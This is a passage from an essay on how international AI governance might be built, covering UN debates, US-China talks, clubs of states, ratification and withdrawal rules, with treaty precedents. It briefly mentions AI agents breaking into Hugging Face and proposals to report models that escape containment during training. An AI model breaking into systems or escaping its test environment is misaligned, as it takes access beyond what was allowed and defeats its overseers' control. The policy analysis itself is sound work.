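At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. The Assembly had already created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI governance in which every member state can take part. Neither can make binding rules, but the panel can give governments a common set of facts to debate. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the panel published an account of the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents as the Assembly opened.

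On 23 September France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what the speakers asked for. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring models' abilities and risks, and fast, accurate reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also wanted common tests, and a way for states to verify each other's commitments. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident. Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*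 (2026) adds that he called for governments to license the most advanced AI.

A UN treaty based on these requests could require developers to test large models during training for the ability to help build biological weapons, and to report any model that escaped its test environment. It probably would not protect the patients whose records went into Wren. None of the proposals Xinhua reports concerned consent, copyright or raters' pay.

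The United States is the main obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The previous day President Trump had called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to a Chinese account of the meeting (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026). But while the Americans refuse, China can take this position without expecting to undergo any oversight itself.

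Most countries could adopt an AI treaty without the leading powers, as they did with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Ninety-five states have signed that treaty, none of which has nuclear weapons. Such an AI treaty might influence public opinion and national laws, but it would not bind the countries that host most of the largest training runs.

### A US-Chinese agreement that others join

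The United States and China could instead agree on rules between themselves and invite others to join, as in the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. They have so far agreed to much less. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that they made no formal AI agreement.

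In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the November round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to the news report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still left out who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A published outcome of the round is hard to find, so there is little basis yet for judging whether the dialogue has achieved anything.

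The incident channel could become useful for training if both countries defined serious incidents to include those before release, such as a model escaping containment during a training run. Without a shared definition, either government can decide that an embarrassing incident was not serious enough to mention. The two countries could later agree on common tests and on a size above which developers must report training runs.

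The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good precedent for two rivals writing a treaty that others join. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then bargained for concessions, including access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Most countries joined, but India, which objected to being treated differently from the nuclear powers, did not.

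A US-Chinese agreement on training could also be too weak. Neither government gains much from rules that mainly protect foreign authors or raters, so they might leave them out and present the rest of the world with a finished text. The agreement would also depend on the two countries' wider relationship. At the September summit they extended their tariff truce by only two months, and the AI talks could end when the truce does.

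### A club of willing states

In the third route, willing countries adopt common rules and require compliance for access to their markets. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* reports that Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI on 21 September, and that more than 20 countries have joined it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. The next day the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

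Britain has a more ambitious plan for membership. In 2027 it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact": human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Independent checks could easily extend to training records, but the four aims do not mention consent or pay.

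A club could adopt the full training standard, because its members would only have to agree with each other. Whether foreign developers complied would depend largely on the size of its market. As a rough guide, a developer that cares only about profit will comply if

*m* × *R* × *k* > *C*,

where *m* is the share of its revenue that comes from the club, *R* is its total revenue, *k* is its profit margin and *C* is the yearly cost of complying. If the developer earns $50 billion at a margin of 30%, and compliance costs $2 billion, the club must account for more than about 13% of its revenue. With 10%, the developer would do better to leave. One more large member could therefore turn an ineffective club into an effective one.

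A club could also use its control of the chip supply. If the Netherlands joined, for example, the members could deny countries that broke the rules access to the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. But the Dutch government would be unlikely to threaten the United States this way, because it is the Netherlands' most powerful military ally.

The United States is also building something like a club of its own. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the administration's plan to spread American standards by exporting American AI technology. A country that depends on American chips and models may hesitate to join a rival club that restricts them. The British plan also has a weakness here, because a compact that needed American approval would probably be vague.

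These routes would suit different parts of an agreement. Only the United States and China can promise restraint by most of the leading developers. A club seems the best hope for rules on consent and pay, and the UN can supply definitions that countries outside both arrangements will accept.

### When the rules take effect

Drafters also have to decide how many countries must ratify an agreement before it takes effect. A low threshold lets willing countries start early, but their companies may then face competitors that don't have to follow the rules. A high threshold protects those companies but makes the treaty easier to block. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty must be ratified by all 44 countries on a list, and after 30 years it still hasn't taken effect.

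The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to limit greenhouse gases, had a more complicated threshold for taking effect. At least 55 countries had to ratify it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States, with 36%, rejected it in 2001. Russia, with about 17%, could then block the protocol by itself, because the remaining countries could reach only about 47%. It ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support Russia's membership of the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

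If a treaty takes effect only after ratification by countries that together hold a share *T* of some total, any country with more than 1 − *T* has a veto. For example, if one country hosted 70% of the world's large training runs, any threshold above 30% would let it block the agreement. Drafters could avoid this by counting only the number of ratifications, but the agreement might then take effect without any country that trains large models.

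It would be better to set different thresholds for different duties. Incident reporting could be useful with only five countries taking part. Rules that cost developers billions could wait until members made up enough of the market, about 13% in the example above, and limits on the largest training runs could wait until both the United States and China had joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also combined different kinds of threshold, since it needed ratification by three named powers and 40 other countries.

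### Reasons to join and help for poorer countries

A government is more likely to join if membership brings something it wants. Apart from sales to other members, an AI agreement could offer chips, access to models, or help with testing models. Britain has already offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute.

The Montreal Protocol combined trade bans with financial help. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for developing countries. These countries also had ten more years to phase out the ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI agreement could similarly pay for regulators and give poorer members more time to set them up. Payments in stages would be safer than a single grant, because later payments could depend on whether a regulator had hired inspectors.

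Countries where many raters live, such as Kenya and the Philippines, have a particular reason to want a common rule on pay, because if one of them raises labelling wages alone, developers can move the work to the other. Developers would gain less by moving the work if both countries belonged to an agreement that covered all the labels a developer buys. But better pay might encourage developers to replace raters with AI, so these governments may want the agreement to include help with job training and new jobs for raters.

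Drafters should also consider what a country could keep if it left. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea still has the weapons (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). An AI agreement would be safer if it offered countries time on chips in a monitored data centre abroad instead of the chips themselves, because the other parties could end the access of a country that left.

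### How Canada left Kyoto

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and promised to keep its average emissions between 2008 and 2012 at 6% below their 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17% above it. The environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost of complying at about C$14 billion and argued that the protocol could not work without binding targets for the United States and China. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, 16 days before the target period ended.

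Canada faced no penalty. Even if it had stayed, the protocol's main penalty would have been weak. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus another 30% in the next period, but nobody could force it to accept a target for that period, and Canada had already decided not to accept one.

A government could try the same thing with AI training. If B's complaint about Wren seemed likely to succeed, A might announce its withdrawal in the hope that the case would lapse. Under the general law of treaties, leaving does not cancel duties a country has already incurred, but Canada's target covered a five-year period that had not ended when it left. An agreement on training should therefore apply its rules to each training run as it happens, so that the breach is complete once the developer has trained on the records. It should also state that open cases continue after a country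 leaves, and require a sealed copy of the training record to be kept somewhere that country does not control.

The remaining parties could still refuse to buy Wren, but they would have much less influence over country A itself.

### How easy leaving should be

A treaty with no exit clause is not necessarily stronger. States may refuse to sign one they cannot leave, particularly while AI is changing so fast, and a government that wants to leave but cannot may cheat instead.

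Finke examined the exit rules in earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found that none specified when the treaty's purpose would be achieved and its restrictions could end. Most of the rules covered countries that wanted to leave early. Finke proposes that an agreement limiting training compute last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for safely relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to address AI that acts outside human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

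A party could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke's example is a country outside the agreement getting enough chips to catch up with its members. The fastest-built leading data centre so far took about four months, so the notice period would give members time to respond. Four months is short but not unusual, since about 28% of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites had shorter notice periods.

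The argument for four months is reasonable for a limit on compute, but less so for a certificate. A hospital that uses a certified model would need longer to replace it if the developer's country left. Rules on consent don't need an expiry date, since better safety research would not make it acceptable to take patients' records without consent. Drafters could put the compute limit in a separate part of the agreement with its own exit clause, so that a country could leave that part and stay in the rest.

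The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, had a stronger deterrent to leaving. If one country gave notice, the treaty ended for all two years later, so a country that left to build more ships also freed its rivals to do so. Japan still gave notice in 1934. This design might suit a limit on training runs agreed by the United States and China, but not rules on pay or consent, because one small country could end the protection for everyone by leaving.

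### The case against binding rules

Opponents of international rules have four serious arguments.

AI is changing too fast for treaties to keep up. Drafters working in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, would probably have written little about AI agents or the large-scale reinforcement learning now used in training. Their rules might still require companies to report on an outdated kind of training. The Kyoto Protocol became outdated in a similar way. It gave binding targets to countries that counted as industrialised in the early 1990s, so China had none even after it became the world's largest emitter. Changing the list would have required the agreement of governments that benefited from it. Kratsios made a related point in February 2026, when he rejected "bureaucracies and centralised control" of AI, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

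Rules also tend to favour large companies. A compliance bill of $1 million is 20% of revenue for a developer that earns $5 million, but 0.002% for one that earns $50 billion. When the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated. Suspicion is therefore reasonable when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic ask for common standards. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned the Security Council about power concentrating in a few companies and countries, and called for more open-source AI. A rule that made publishers of downloadable models responsible for everyone who trained them further could end much open-source work.

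The largest markets or the most active negotiators will have the most say in what "ethical" means. According to CSIS, the Trump administration complained in its AI Action Plan that international efforts often promote "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that China has growing influence over them. People in smaller countries might have the same complaint about Americans and Europeans. Once companies may sell only models that meet a standard, a disagreement about values also becomes a trade barrier.

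The last argument is that careful countries will lose to careless ones. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Finke puts that lead over China at about seven months. If the rules slowed American progress by 10% while China's continued at the same rate, the lead would shrink by about 1.2 months a year and disappear in roughly six years. Americans who believe Chinese developers will respect human rights less could then object to the rules on ethical grounds. The risk is greater if China can sign an agreement and cheat on it.

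### What supporters can reply

Supporters can answer the first argument by keeping technical details out of the main treaty. The Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the changes bind every party without new ratification. Countries could similarly consent to a main AI treaty, with compute thresholds and test methods in an annex that parties review every year. Governments would have to trust the majority, so they might accept binding votes only on details that could change without burdening them much.

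The evidence on market concentration is a good reason to exempt small developers from costly audits or to pay for their assessments from a common fund, but it is a weaker argument against having any rules. Johnson and colleagues found that the overall increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it persisted among advertising suppliers. The AI industry is also already concentrated, and small companies that license their data now have to compete with larger ones that don't.

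Without an international standard on values, countries may end up with an American or Chinese one. The American export plan is meant to spread American standards. A small country might have more influence over a treaty, where it has a vote, than over a foreign supplier's rules. This argument for a treaty doesn't settle which values to include, so the common rules should stay short.

Supporters have only a partial answer to the argument about rivals. Many of the rules, such as keeping a list of datasets, would cause little or no delay. Even if certification delayed every American release by six weeks, the lead would shrink only once, from about 30 weeks to 24. Supporters also point out that a dangerous model could harm the country that built it. Amodei told the Security Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", as BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security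 risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports. If he is right, cutting safety tests to win the race may not protect anyone.

But opponents are right that a country should not accept strict limits on its most advanced training if it cannot tell whether its rivals comply. The best response is to make such limits conditional on verification and on rivals joining. Supporters would add that waiting also has risks. Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, planned to argue in July that countries reached international agreement on nuclear weapons only after the world had seen what they could do, according to The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026).

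### An order of steps

An agreement could begin with duties that cost little and add stricter ones as the parties learn what works.

| Step | What countries would do | What they should show first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared definitions and incident reports | Tell each other about serious incidents, including during training | Officials in different countries classify the same past incidents alike |
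| 2. Common tests and training records | Require developers to use the same tests and keep the same records | Developers report most of the incidents that come to light in other ways |
| 3. Recognised certificates | Accept certificates from approved assessors abroad | Assessors from different countries agree, and find violations planted to test them |
| 4. Binding penalties | Fine developers, exclude models or sanction governments | False findings are rare, appeals work, and enough of the market has joined |

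For the first step, officials in Washington, Beijing and London could each independently classify the same 50 past incidents. They would then discuss the cases they disagreed on and rewrite the definition. This would reveal no secrets and could take a few weeks.

Before moving to the second step, the parties need to know how many incidents go unreported. They can estimate this by comparing developers' reports with those from journalists and whistleblowers. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, journalists and whistleblowers report 20, and 10 appear on both lists. Developers then reported half of the incidents on the second list. If they also reported half of all incidents, there were about 80. The true number is probably higher, because large incidents are more likely to appear on both lists and small ones on neither.

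The test for the third step is harder. A volunteer developer could hide 20 prohibited datasets among its training files, and teams of assessors from several countries could search for them separately. If a team found all 20, the parties could be 95% confident that it would miss less than about 14% of similar violations (because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A team that found only 12 would not be ready to issue certificates that foreign hospitals would rely on. The trial should include forged consent forms as well as hidden files, because a real developer might try either.

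The fourth step could start with a trial year in which the council published findings but imposed no penalties. Developers could appeal, and independent reviewers could re-examine every finding of a violation and a sample of the cases where the council found none. Governments would then have some idea of how often the council was wrong before a mistake could shut a company out of its market. Penalties for missing records could start sooner than penalties for unsafe training.

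Countries could easily get stuck at the first step, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors. The agreement should therefore set a date for each test and specify what happens if a country refuses to take part. For example, members could stop recognising certificates from a country that had not let foreign assessors test its regulator within three years.

This gradual approach is also too slow for the most dangerous training. The ozone treaties began with the Vienna Convention of 1985, an agreement to do research, and added limits two years later. Finke argues that AI is advancing too quickly for that sequence, and would impose restrictions first and work out the conditions for relaxing them afterwards. Restricting first makes sense for training runs that could do irreversible harm, provided the parties can verify the restrictions, but less sense for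 Wren, whose developer could be made to retrain it and compensate the patients even if the case took a year.
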